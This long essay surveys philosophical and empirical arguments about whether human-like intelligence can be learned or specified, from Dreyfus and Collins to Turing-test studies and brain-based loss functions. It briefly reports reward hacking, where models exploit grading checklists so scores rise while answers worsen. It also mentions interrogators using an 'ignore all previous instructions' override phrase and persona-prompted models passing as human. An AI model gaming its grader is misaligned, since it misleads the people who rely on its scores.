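Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, thought that people avoid the regress because their everyday understanding is a background of skills and practices rather than a store of facts. Following the philosopher Martin Heidegger, *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* describes someone using a hammer. She exercises a skill in a setting of other equipment, purposes and social roles, and need not represent any of it in her mind. Likewise, a child who plays with liquids and solids every day for several years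 may simply learn to tell typical cases apart and respond to them. There might then be no theory behind the child's common sense for researchers to find. The philosopher Edmund Husserl spent twenty-five years trying to spell out what people understand about everyday objects, and concluded that the task was infinite.

By 1992 most researchers had given up trying to produce general intelligence from rules and facts. In his new introduction to *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992), Dreyfus describes the dispute as "a bygone period of history", but grants that the failure did not prove this sort of AI impossible. He had wrongly predicted that no computer would ever beat a chess grandmaster. He reasoned that masters take in the board as a whole instead of searching through trees of moves, but computers won by searching. His account of how grandmasters think may still be right. If so, chess programs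 reached human-level performance without becoming human-like.

The regress is an objection to programs that need a rule in order to apply a rule. A trained network does not look up anything to decide whether it is at a birthday party. Its input causes its output through the connection weights, much as pinching causes squeaking. The brothers saw this clearly, and thought that networks might vindicate Heidegger by showing that intelligent behaviour needs no theory of the world. (A network could still contain something like rules that nobody wrote. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) argues that language models can acquire tacit knowledge in the sense defined by the philosopher Martin Davies, which consists of implicitly represented rules that causally affect behaviour.)

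In *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do*, Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1992) worried about how networks generalise. A network should respond to a new case as it did to earlier cases of the same type, but they asked, "What counts as the same type?" Sequence questions in intelligence tests always have more than one possible answer, although most people share a sense of which is reasonable. A network that answers differently may have been using another definition of "same type". Dreyfus and Dreyfus illustrate this with what they call a legend, in which the army trained a network on photographs of woods with and without tanks. The network did well on photographs that the trainers had held back, but failed completely on a new batch. The original pictures with tanks came from a sunny day and those without from a cloudy one, so the network had learned to detect shadows.

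### Choosing what to record

Dreyfus's problem of relevance may therefore return in the choice of training data. Dreyfus and Dreyfus pointed out that the designer of a network selects the features that represent each situation, and so decides in advance what the network can treat as relevant. Later engineers could feed in raw pixels or text instead, but somebody still had to decide which pictures to take. The trainers in the tank legend had photographs of tanks, but none of sunny woods without a tank.

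A complete brain recording leaves much less to choose, because it keeps both the relevant and the irrelevant. People with common sense make the remaining choices, such as whose brain to record and for how long, and the number of these choices is finite. The frames program had to work out what was relevant anew in every situation, without common sense. So the regress does not return, although Pope's worry about features that nobody thought to measure still applies.

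The brothers suggested in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* that a network might need the size, architecture and initial connections of a human brain to share people's sense of what is reasonable. To learn from its own experience, it would also need human needs and emotions, and a body that can get hurt. These conditions on the learner and its life do not rule out a workable objective, and someone could try to meet them by specifying how humans learn.

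Experts in a field have seen different cases in different orders, yet they tend to agree about a new one. Dreyfus and Dreyfus doubted that learning by association alone could explain this agreement, and attributed it to beginners starting from the same taught rules. A chess student learns to count material and control the centre, and although she eventually stops using these rules, the early teaching shapes everything she learns afterwards. If they are right, a recording of her play after she became a master captures the effects of that teaching but not the lessons themselves.

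### Collins on knowledge that belongs to a society

Harry Collins, a sociologist who has studied gravitational-wave physicists for forty-five years, attributes agreement among experts to the groups they belong to. He divides tacit knowledge into kinds, only one of which is very hard to capture in a recording.

Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could write down but have not. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, give the example of an early gas laser design. Scientists who worked from the circuit diagram naturally put a heavy capacitor on the bench, and their lasers failed. Those who had spent time with a group whose laser worked tended to mount the capacitor upside down above the top electrode, as that group did. This kept one lead short, which turned out to be essential, but a builder could succeed without knowing why. The explanation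 reached the written literature only later. Somatic tacit knowledge, such as knowing how to ride a bicycle, depends on the body. Collins thinks that physics could in principle explain cycling completely, but that people cannot calculate fast enough to use the explanation as they ride.

Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and people acquire and keep it by taking part in that society. Unlike a salute, which is always roughly the same movement, a greeting has to change with the company, and the same gesture in the wrong setting can seem hostile or like a joke. Scientists also rely on this knowledge. Collins once sent several gravitational-wave physicists a paper by a physics professor that attacked the standard design of their detectors. One called it "professionally done", but they recognised it as fringe work because they had never heard of the author or the journal and the style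 was wrong. They chose not to pursue it, though they knew they might be ignoring an unknown Einstein. According to Collins and Thorne, physicists learn to make such judgements mostly by talking with other physicists in small, closed groups. A model might derive similar criteria from the statistics of published text, but Collins and Thorne argue that a purely statistical test would also exclude every radical new idea.

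Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, concludes that intelligence is a property of societies and that an individual brain mostly extracts knowledge from the groups around it. He compares the individual to a thermometer, whose reading depends on the liquid it is in. On this view, a recording of one brain would mostly show what one person drew from those groups over time.

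If the physicist has absorbed her group's standards, they affect what she does, so a recording of her can capture the standards as she understood them at the time, and a model that predicts her well will reject the same fringe papers. The recording misses whatever the group knows and she doesn't, and it cannot include later changes. In five years, her colleagues may take seriously an idea that they now laugh at. She would learn of this by talking to them, and an accurate model of her could do the same if they included it in the conversation. A model that nobody talks to would keep applying the old standard. For a defender of recordings, Collins's argument is a reason to record a whole community, or to make continued contact with people part of the objective.

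Collins does not rule this out for machines. He suggests that a machine might acquire a moral sense if a family raised it, and he and Thorne accept that models able to follow speech could pick up more of what experts know, given the right structured exposure. He also disagrees with Dreyfus about the importance of the body. People with severe physical disabilities become fluent in their society's language, and Collins argues that someone immersed deeply enough in a group's talk can pass for a member without sharing its practical work. If so, a machine may need social contact more than a body.

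An essay in The Hinternet (2025) extends the point to groups much smaller than a profession. Its example is twin boys who call cows "bows" because they enjoy watching their mother's face when they do. The essay argues that most human activities are like this. They have no names and exist only in one village, family or couple, so no list of tasks includes them. The essay concedes that universal surveillance, with neural implants, might let a machine learn even these games as they arise, but it objects on moral grounds, calling this the worst possible outcome.

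### Work that professionals cannot agree on

David Bachman, a professor of mathematics and computer science, makes a present-day version of the argument from shared standards. In *Why AGI is impossible*, he argues that training by reward requires a consistent reward, so AI can match people only where professionals agree on what counts as good work. A model told half the time that 1 + 1 = 2 and half the time that it is 3 will have a hard time learning anything, and a model with inconsistent rewards learns to produce the average. Code and proofs can be checked for correctness, doctors mostly agree on diagnoses, and designers have accepted principles. Fine art has no agreed standard, so he expects AI always to struggle with it.

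Whether a system learns the average depends on its objective. Suppose that 60% of critics approve only of spare paintings and 40% only of crowded ones, and that a system scores 1 whenever a randomly chosen critic approves. Its mean score is 0.6 if it always paints spare pictures, 0.4 if it always paints crowded ones and 0.5 if it alternates. Training therefore pushes it towards the majority taste and not towards an average picture, which no critic would approve of. If the system also knows which critic is judging, it can score 1 every time, just as the clock improved predictions about the coffee drinker. A system that minimises log loss on the confused arithmetic lessons will give each answer a probability of one half, because it learns exactly how often the teacher gives each answer but learns no arithmetic.

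Engineers have tried to supply a standard for tasks whose answers can't be checked. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) trained language models on checklists that included subjective criteria, and got better results than training on simple rating scales. This is only a partial reply to Bachman, because the experiments were in medicine and science, where professionals agree on a good deal. The method of Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, applies when all the criteria on a checklist indicate one shared target, and fine art may have no such target. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes another problem, which is that models can learn to exploit a checklist, so that their scores rise while their answers get worse.

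A better reply is that a learner does not need anyone to judge its attempts if it has examples of skilled work. Rewards carry much less information than a book, which gives a learner every word. Turing noted that a teacher who can communicate only through rewards and punishments can convey no more information than the number given, and he pitied the child who had to discover the text of a poem by guessing and being hit for each mistake.

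*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) compared AI writing with writing by human experts, using 28 readers with postgraduate training in writing and 516 general readers. When the models worked from prompts alone, the trained readers had a six- to eightfold preference for the human writers, while the general readers rated the AI's writing higher for quality. Agreement about quality was only moderate among the trained readers, at 0.41 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and almost absent among the general readers, at 0.08. Yet once the models had trained on authors' books, readers preferred the models' writing to the experts', so the training worked despite the lack of consensus about quality.

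Readers' preferences measure performance, and a model could please readers without writing as any person would. But Bachman's consensus is the wrong requirement for human-like intelligence. Human painters disagree about what is good and paint accordingly, so a system that reproduced only what they all agreed on would not paint like any of them.

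## The case that human behaviour has no fixed distribution to learn from

A system that has learned how many critics prefer spare paintings can keep pleasing them only while their tastes stay roughly the same. Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith argue that human behaviour in general never stays the same for long enough to learn from, so no record of what people have done, however large, is an adequate sample of what they will do next. They set out the argument in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), expanded it into a book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (second edition 2025), and restated it in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026). They conclude that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine that equals human intelligence in every area, is mathematically impossible.

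### The argument from complex systems

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Human intelligence comes from a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social surroundings.
2. Complex systems keep producing new kinds of behaviour, so the probabilities of what they will do keep changing.
3. A trained model is reliable only on cases from the distribution that supplied its training data.
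4. So no sample of human behaviour is adequate for training a model of human intelligence.
5. Nobody can write down equations for such a system either. Computers can only run models, so no computer can have human intelligence.

*Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)* (Simon, 2023) goes through the properties that, according to the book, make a system complex rather than just complicated. In Newton's physics, mass and velocity are enough to work out how any two bodies will interact. In a living cell, by contrast, different kinds of molecule do different jobs, a molecule can take on a new job, and new kinds of part can appear. Societies change in similar ways. For example, a record of how people behaved on trains before mobile phones existed could not have included anyone looking at a phone.

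A spam filter learns from emails that people have already sorted, and it works as long as new emails resemble the old ones. When spammers change their wording, the distribution changes, and a low loss on last year's emails becomes weak evidence of how well the filter will do on this year's. Landgrebe and Smith think this problem always applies to models trained on human behaviour.

### Averages that describe nobody

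Landgrebe and Smith express the claim about changing probabilities in terms of ergodicity. A process is ergodic if the average of one case over a long time equals the average of many cases at one time. For example, throwing one fair die a thousand times gives an average of about 3.5, and so does throwing a thousand fair dice once.

Their example of a non-ergodic process is a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a gambler's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. The average of the two factors is 1.05, so the average wealth of a large crowd of gamblers grows by 5% a round. But a gambler who wins as often as she loses has 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of her money left after every two rounds, a loss of about 5% a round. If everyone starts with $100, after a hundred rounds the typical gambler has about 50 cents, while a few enormous winners bring the expected wealth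 to about $13,000.

The gamble is non-ergodic, yet it is easy to learn. Anyone who watches a few dozen rounds can work out the two factors and roughly how often each comes up, and then simulate any number of gamblers. Landgrebe and Smith grant that this example is simple but deny that it generalises to real complex systems. If they are right, something other than non-ergodicity must make those systems unlearnable.

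A process can also be non-ergodic while its distribution stays fixed. Suppose that half of all people accept coffee 90% of the time and the other half accept it 10% of the time. The average across people is 50%, so a model that always predicts 50% describes everyone poorly, but a model given a person's last ten answers can nearly always identify which group she belongs to. The formal definition of ergodicity that Landgrebe and Smith use applies only to systems whose probabilities do not change over time. Their argument instead requires non-stationarity, which means that the probabilities themselves change.

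Non-stationarity is a practical problem for engineers, but it does not always rule out a learning objective in principle. Solomonoff's bound on prediction error applies even to a coffee drinker whose tastes change with every cup, provided that some program computes the change. Landgrebe and Smith's argument would rule out a learning objective only if human behaviour changed in a way that no program computes. They do not claim that it does. They are strict materialists, and in 2019 they described the brain as a system that follows the laws of nature but is too complex to model.

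### Conversations that depend on the distant past

A process has the Markov property if its next state depends only on its present state. Snakes and ladders is an example, because a player's next square depends only on her current square and the die. Landgrebe and Smith argue that conversation lacks this property. In their example, Mary says something in the seventh round of a conversation with Jack that makes sense only in light of the third. Her remark reminds Jack of an experience she knows nothing about, and he replies with that in mind. Mary cannot see what prompted his reply, although it makes sense to Jack.

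The standard statistical models that Landgrebe and Smith considered do assume the Markov property, or make other assumptions that conversation violates, such as that each change is independent of what came before. They also held that neural networks must satisfy the same assumptions because these networks are a special case of such models. But a language model takes the whole conversation so far as its input, so it can use the third round in its reply to the seventh. Any process that depends on its past also becomes a Markov process if its present state is defined to include that past.

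Jack's experience is a harder case, because it is not in the transcript. Landgrebe and Smith conclude that his reply is "purely random", like the decay of a radioactive atom. The comparison does not support their conclusion, because physicists know the probability of decay very precisely, even though nobody can predict when a given atom will decay. The same paper cites radioactive decay as a process that equations describe well. Jack's reply is not random in any case, since it follows from something he remembers, which the transcript leaves out.

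For this reason, Landgrebe and Smith say that utterances alone can never be adequate training data. People interpret each remark before they answer it, and nobody else can observe the interpretation. This is a good objection to training on transcripts, but a much weaker one to training on a complete recording of Jack's brain, which would include whatever activity his remembering and interpreting consist of.

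### Practical difficulty and logical impossibility

In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, William Rapaport (2024), a computer scientist and philosopher at Smith's university, argues that Landgrebe and Smith's book shows at most a practical difficulty. His standard for a proof of mathematical impossibility is the halting problem, which Landgrebe and Smith cite themselves. Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. The proof assumes that such a program exists and derives a contradiction, so it covers every program that anyone could write. The book examines the known types of mathematical model and argues that none of them fits a complex system, but it has no proof like Turing's.

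That leaves the possibility of an unknown type of model. Smith said in University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher* (2022) that overcoming the barriers would take a revolution in mathematics more significant than the invention of the calculus. The book argues that no such revolution will come, relying partly on the views of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg. Rapaport replies that our hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined the calculus, and that two great physicists can be wrong about what later mathematicians will do.

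Rapaport also denies that a machine needs a perfect model. The book's standard for self-driving cars is the kind of reliability that a mathematical proof provides, which human drivers don't come close to meeting. A balloonist can fly without tracking every atom of gas, and the extra information would only distract her. People act on partial models of the world, and Rapaport suspects that complete models would overwhelm them with detail and leave them unable to act.

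This reply is strong if the aim is a machine somewhere in the range of human ability, as it is for Rapaport. If the aim is human-like intelligence, more depends on which details the model leaves out. But even a model of one particular person does not have to be perfect, because her friends still recognise her after a bad night's sleep, when her brain is in a state it has never been in before.

### New behaviour from a fixed rule

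A fixed rule can keep producing new results, as when a program counts upwards and prints a different number each time. Likewise, a person can keep surprising everyone even if the source of human behaviour is fixed, so the case depends on whether that source changes.

The book argues against this in a passage that Rapaport quotes. It claims that even an approximate model of a complex system must fail because its results "deviate exponentially from reality". This does happen in chaotic systems, in which small differences grow very quickly. One of the simplest takes a number *x* between 0 and 1 and repeatedly replaces it with 4*x*(1 − *x*). If one series starts at 0.3 and another at 0.300001, both are at 0.043 after ten steps, but after twenty the first is at 0.94 and the second at 0.03. Knowing the starting point to only five decimal places is therefore not enough to predict where the series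 will be after twenty steps.

But the rule is easy to recover from the data. The series that starts at 0.3 continues 0.84, 0.54, 0.99. An observer who guesses that the rule has the form *rx*(1 − *x*) can find *r* from the first two numbers, since 0.84 / (0.3 × 0.7) = 4. If she assumes only that the rule is some quadratic, she needs all four numbers. She still can't forecast the series for long, but she can produce new series that behave the same way. Like the original, they will spend about 20% of their time below 0.1 and about 20% above 0.9.

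Likewise, a model of the coffee drinker has to match the probabilities of what she might say, but it doesn't have to predict what she will say next Thursday. If the model's errors compound until its conversation differs from the one she actually has, it hasn't failed, just as a rule hasn't failed when two series generated by it end up in different places.

Such a simple system shows only that something can be impossible to forecast for long and still be possible to learn. It has one variable, no noise and a rule that fits on a line, and it is ergodic, so Landgrebe and Smith would not count it as complex. Systems such as the solar system, whose orbits are chaotic over very long times, lie between this example and a brain. Simon agrees that approximations are harder to find when a system is more chaotic or its distribution changes more, but he doubts that good enough ones are unavailable in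 principle. He points to NASA's success with missions such as DART, which deliberately crashed a spacecraft into an asteroid.

Landgrebe and Smith claim that nobody can find out how a complex system works. They now say explicitly that they would not consider such a system uncomputable if someone did. Simulating a brain from physics would require knowing the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, the forces on them, and everything in the surroundings that affects them. This is a powerful objection to simulating a brain particle by particle, but Rapaport disputes that a model needs anything like that much detail. Whether a learner could find a good enough model in a feasible amount of time is a separate question about computation.

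Landgrebe and Smith add that even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one path of a non-ergodic system, and so would not predict an open environment. But a person cannot predict an open environment either. They define intelligence as the ability to respond suitably to such an environment without preparation, and they say the human brain has this ability. An exact simulation that received new inputs would respond as the brain does, so it would be intelligent by their definition. The rest of their argument is therefore about what people can measure and learn, not about what a complete recording could specify.

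### Uses that nobody can list

Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman give a different reason to think that no fixed description can cover human behaviour. In *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022), they argue that nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance. A screwdriver can drive a screw, open a tin of paint, wedge a door or, tied to a stick, spear a fish. These uses have no natural order, and none can be deduced from the others. New uses also depend on new purposes and objects, and nobody could have thought of opening a tin of paint before there were tins. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman conclude that an algorithm cannot find new uses as organisms can.

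A person can recognise members of a collection without having a list of them. Nobody can list every English sentence, yet a reader with a finite brain recognises a new one immediately. Similarly, a person who sees that a screwdriver is long, stiff and thin at one end can work out that it would fit under the lid of a tin, even if she has never seen anyone do this. A machine that has learned how shapes, materials and forces work could in principle do the same, and so find uses that a designer's list will leave out.

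Even a complete list of uses for a screwdriver would not help much. A short program that prints every possible string of English words in order of length will eventually print every use that anyone could describe, along with far more nonsense. It is harder to tell which strings describe something that would work and be worth doing, and Roli and colleagues have not proved that no algorithm can do this.

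Roli and colleagues' argument has more force against a narrow dataset. If every recorded person uses a screwdriver only on screws, the loss does not depend on whether a model can identify other uses, just as it did not depend on the tea that nobody offered the coffee drinker. Roli and colleagues also think that organisms notice new uses because they have goals of their own. That argument is more about how people come to have goals than about whether uses can be listed.

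### Whether a computer could calculate what a brain does

Some critics go further than Landgrebe and Smith and hold that the brain does something no computer can calculate. The best known is the physicist Roger Penrose, who argues from Gödel's incompleteness theorem. *Mind Mechanism and Materialism* (2025), from the site Against Professional Philosophy, sets out the assumptions behind arguments of this kind. Suppose that a machine could prove exactly what an ideal human mathematician can prove. If the machine proves no falsehoods of a certain basic kind, Gödel's method gives a true statement that the machine cannot prove. The mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that the statement is true, so the machine does not capture her full ability.

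Defenders of machine intelligence reply that the mathematician has learned only that the statement is true *if* the machine is sound. To assert the statement itself, she would need good reason to think the machine is sound, and she may have none. A machine can also copy her next move by adding the new statement to its assumptions, then finding the next such statement and adding that. The simplest reply is that real mathematicians make mistakes. A machine that never proved anything false would not be a faithful copy of one, so the argument does not apply to human-like intelligence.

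Another argument starts from real numbers, which physicists use to describe quantities such as the voltage across a nerve cell's membrane. These numbers have infinitely many decimal places. There are far more real numbers than programs, so most of them have a sequence of digits that no program can produce. If a brain's behaviour depended on every digit of its voltages, no computer could reproduce it exactly.

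Brains are noisy, though. Suppose, for illustration, that a cell's voltage varies over a range of 100 millivolts and that random jitter moves it by about 0.01 millivolts. The cell then has about 10,000 distinguishable levels, which a computer can store in 14 bits. Jitter constantly changes any finer digits of the voltage, so they cannot carry a reliable signal. If the brain is chaotic, they can still affect which of several statements a person makes. But a simulation that uses random digits with the same statistics will produce each of those statements about as often as the person would. Turing proposed imitating the differential analyser in this way.

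This reply depends on noise in the brain being ordinary randomness. Penrose thinks that the brain uses physical processes that no computer could simulate even statistically. If he is right, no loss function could make a computer match a person, however good the recording. But the main argument that such processes exist relies on Gödel's theorem, and that argument is weak for the reasons above.

### Open conversation and the Turing test

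Landgrebe and Smith also made a testable claim. The first version of their 2019 paper, *There is no general AI*, had the subtitle *Why Turing machines cannot pass the Turing test*. In Turing's test, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. By December 2019 Landgrebe and Smith had changed the title and no longer considered the test in Turing's form a useful criterion. They asked instead for a machine that can see its partner and hold a spoken conversation of any length without requiring special effort from the partner. They still predicted that most people would quickly sense that something was wrong with a machine. GPT-2, one of the language models they discussed, had answered only 4.1% of questions correctly on a question-answering test.

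Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers to play eight rounds each, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator chatted with a person and an AI system side by side for up to five minutes, on any subject, and then chose which was human. Some of the AI systems had a "persona" prompt, which told them to act as an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture. Others were given some background information and told only to convince the interrogator that they were human. The study also included ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, to check that interrogators were paying attention. The results come from 1,023 games, and *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) had already reported the main findings. Jones and Bergen then ran another 396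 games with 205 new participants and fifteen-minute conversations.

| AI system | Chosen as the human, 5 minutes | Chosen as the human, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
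| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | not tested |

An interrogator who guessed at random would choose the machine half the time. With the persona prompt, interrogators chose every model at least about that often overall, even in the longer games. Interrogators who knew more about language models or used chatbots more often were no more accurate.

Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, got the opposite result. They ran 37 games in a laboratory with no time limit, and interrogators identified the machine in 36 of them. They also ran 37 games of Turing's introductory version, in which a man pretends to be a woman, and interrogators were right in only 16. They suggest that short time limits may explain why machines passed in other studies. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) similarly criticises earlier tests as too short and simple.

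Game length is probably not the main reason for the difference. Temtsin and colleagues' games against the machine lasted about fourteen minutes on average, close to the fifteen minutes in which GPT-5 passed, and longer games in their data did not produce significantly more correct answers. But they tested GPT-4-Turbo, an older model, and told it to write in formal language. It did poorly, as did GPT-4o without a persona in Jones and Bergen's study. The result is good evidence about GPT-4-Turbo with that prompt, but much weaker evidence about later models.

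These experiments undermine the reasons for the December 2019 claim, but they do not refute it as Landgrebe and Smith worded it, because none involved speech or sight or lasted for hours. If utterances are too erratic to model and human conversation is too varied for any training set, a machine should also fail in a fifteen-minute typed conversation on any topic the interrogator likes. Landgrebe and Smith still held in 2026 that machines cannot cope with sequences of words absent from their training material. But a typical conversation in the longer games had 22 messages, and hardly any conversation of that length appears word for word in a training set.

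The prompts also show one way to handle a changing world. Jones and Bergen gave the models news stories from after their training ended, and details such as the students' current course list. The models received these new facts as input, much as a person hears the news, with no change to their weights. This works for new facts but may not work for deeper changes in how people think or behave.

One finding gives Landgrebe and Smith some support. Interrogators were most accurate when they did something strange, such as typing nonsense or telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions. They were among the least accurate when they asked about human experiences, which people have written about extensively. This is consistent with the models imitating people well where they have plenty of data and badly elsewhere. However, few interrogators tried the strange approaches, and those who did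 may have been better at the game.

GPT-4.5's score of 73% is also less human-like than it looks. Interrogators compare each witness with their own idea of what a person is like, and the model matched that idea better than the human witnesses did. Jones and Bergen point out that some people also come across as more human than others, and that the human witnesses, unlike the model, were not told to play a slang-using nineteen-year-old. Still, a model that reproduced the human witnesses exactly would win about half of its games.

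## The case for specifying how humans learn instead of what they can do

A person's behaviour can keep changing throughout her life while the way she learns stays much the same. Someone who wants a fixed target might therefore specify the learner and leave out what it later learns, as Turing suggested with his child programme.

In his section of *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a research roadmap by Patrick Mineault and others, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador compares AI researchers to alien archaeologists who want to make a car. They could build something else that carries people, such as a train. They could copy the car part by part, but they might reproduce every groove of the tyres in steel because they don't know that tyres have to be elastic. Or they could repeat the process by which simple cars developed into complicated ones. Zador would take this last approach to the brain, training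 machines through stages that follow the course of evolution. Others would start from a newborn brain and its built-in training signals, which evolution has already produced.

### Many specific loss functions

Engineers tend to use mathematically simple losses, such as the log loss on the next word of a text. Adam Marblestone thinks that the brain's losses are numerous and specific, and that AI research has neglected them. In *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience*, Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016) proposed that the brain adjusts its connections to reduce losses, and that these losses differ between brain areas and change as a child develops. They also proposed that this learning happens within an architecture already suited to the problems an animal faces. They expect specific losses mainly because the senses supply far more patterns than anyone needs, so even a powerful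 general-purpose learner might not learn what humans need to know in the order they need to know it.

On this account, early signals help to build later ones. A duckling first stores a template of its parent, then uses it to set goals that help it learn other skills, such as foraging. In an essay for Asterisk, Marblestone describes a longer chain from a 2012 computer model of infant vision by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman. The model learns to recognise hands and the direction of gaze without anyone having to define either. It starts with a crude detector for one object moving another. The mover is often a hand, so the detector supplies labels for learning what hands look like. People tend to look towards hands, so a system that can find hands and faces can learn to judge where someone is looking. Following another person's gaze then helps an infant to imitate.

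The best evidence that animals make their own training signals comes from songbirds. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and then practises it thousands of times. Some of its dopamine neurons respond according to whether a note came out closer to the remembered song or further from it. When the bird sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress the error signals. The bird therefore scores itself against a standard it learned and changes the scoring to suit the occasion.

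Marblestone also cites a 2023 survey of the mouse brain, which found a disproportionate share of the brain's distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. He thinks evolution needs distinct cell types to wire particular neurons together without learning, so he expects many of them wherever the brain computes innate rewards. This evidence is weaker, because those regions also control functions like hormones and body temperature, which may need specialised cells whether or not the regions train anything.

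### A learning part and a steering part

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, has proposed a source for these signals. In *Two subsystems* (2026), part of a series on brain-like AI, he divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem makes up more than 90% of the brain's volume and includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. It starts with more or less random connections and at first produces nothing useful. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains innate circuits that hardly learn. It runs reflexes and sends rewards and other training signals to the rest of the brain. Byrnes thinks that the cortex learns in roughly similar ways in squirrels and humans, but that they learn different things mainly because their brainstems reward different things, which might be burying nuts for a squirrel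 and gaining status for a human.

The division explains why mammals process vision twice. A mouse runs from an expanding dark shape overhead, which is often a bird of prey. Its visual cortex may well learn to recognise such shapes, but the neurons that do so vary from mouse to mouse, so evolution could not wire them to the escape reflex in advance. The Steering Subsystem therefore needs its own simple visual system, which in mammals is the superior colliculus, part of the brainstem.

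The same fact is a problem for the whole theory. If innate circuits have no access to learned concepts, it is unclear how hearing a word could make someone fear something.

### From a moving blob to the word "spider"

*Neuroscience of human social instincts*, in which Byrnes tries to solve this problem, uses fear of spiders as an example.

1. An innate detector in the brainstem responds to small things that skitter. It is crude, so it also responds to centipedes and misses a venomous spider that is sitting still.
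2. The detector sets off a reaction. The heart speeds up, the eyes turn towards the spider, and attention shifts there too. Someone who was daydreaming about a pop star is now thinking about the spider.
3. A small group of neurons, probably in or near the amygdala, receives signals from many parts of the cortex and learns to predict the reaction. The reaction itself serves as the correct answer, so nobody has to supply a label.
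4. Connections from cortical neurons that help the prediction get stronger, and the others fade.
5. The predictor's output can then set off the reaction by itself. When a friend says there is a spider behind her, the listener's spider neurons become active, the predictor responds, and she feels the jolt without having seen anything.

The shift of attention keeps the predictor from learning to fear pop stars. Byrnes also suggests that this predictor learns only while a person attends to what she sees, so imagining a spider uses the predictor without retraining it.

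A simple learning rule shows how the fourth step can pick out the right neurons. Suppose "spider" and "basement" each have a weight that starts at zero, and the predicted reaction is the sum of the weights for whichever concepts are active. After each event, every active weight changes by 0.4 times the error, which is the actual reaction minus the predicted one. The first time there is a spider in the basement, the reaction is 1 and the prediction is 0, so both weights rise to 0.4. On the next visit the basement is empty and there is no reaction, so the basement weight falls to 0.24. After ten such pairs of visits, the spider weight is about 0.91 and the basement weight about 0.05. The predicted fear now depends mostly on the learned concept of a spider, even though the innate circuit responds only to moving blobs.

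Byrnes uses the same mechanisms to explain compassion. A predictor trained on a person's own pleasure might briefly respond to how someone else seems to feel, and a separate innate signal for friend or enemy would determine whether that person's pleasure counts as a reward or a penalty. He is very confident about the detectors and predictors but much less confident about this circuit. The 2026 version of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* still presents the account as a sketch.

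If something like this is right, an engineer could give a machine a human-like fear of spiders without describing the fear. But somebody would still have to describe the innate circuits, and nobody yet knows most of them. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* lists inferring the brain's loss functions as a separate research project from training networks to match brain activity. Specifying how humans learn would therefore reduce the amount of description needed but not eliminate it, and the size of the reduction would depend on how much is innate.

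### The argument from the genome

The genome puts a limit on that amount. *The complete sequence of a human genome* gives its length as 3,054,815,472 base pairs, not counting a tiny amount of DNA outside the cell nucleus. Each pair is one of four possibilities and so carries at most two bits, which makes about 6.1 billion bits, or three quarters of a gigabyte. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, compares a figure of this size with the brain's wiring. He assumes 10¹¹ neurons with 1,000 connections each. Picking out one neuron from 10¹¹ takes log₂ 10¹¹ ≈ 37 bits, so a list of where every connection goes would need

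10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits.

That is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. A genome can list the wiring of a very small brain, such as that of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, but the human genome is too small to list the wiring of a human brain, let alone everything an adult can do.

These numbers don't quite show that the genome must specify a learner, though many people conclude that they do. *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024), for example, argues that the genome specifies a process of development, which builds a brain that can learn from experience. But a connection takes 37 bits to specify only when the list of connections has no pattern. A rule such as "connect to your four nearest neighbours" can wire a grid of any size. Zador argues from the same numbers that the genome contains compressed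 wiring rules and that most animal behaviour is innate. Young deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig burrows like those of their biological parents.

Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested how far a skill can be compressed. Their main network read handwritten digits and had about 600,000 connections. A second network, with roughly 2,000 parameters, served as its genome. Each neuron in the main network had a binary label, and the genome network took two neurons' labels and returned the strength of the connection between them. The researchers trained the main network for a few steps, fitted the genome network to the result, used it to generate a new main network, and repeated the cycle. The final genome network could generate a main network that read 94% of new digits correctly before any training. A network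 with random initial connections read 10% correctly before training and about 98% after.

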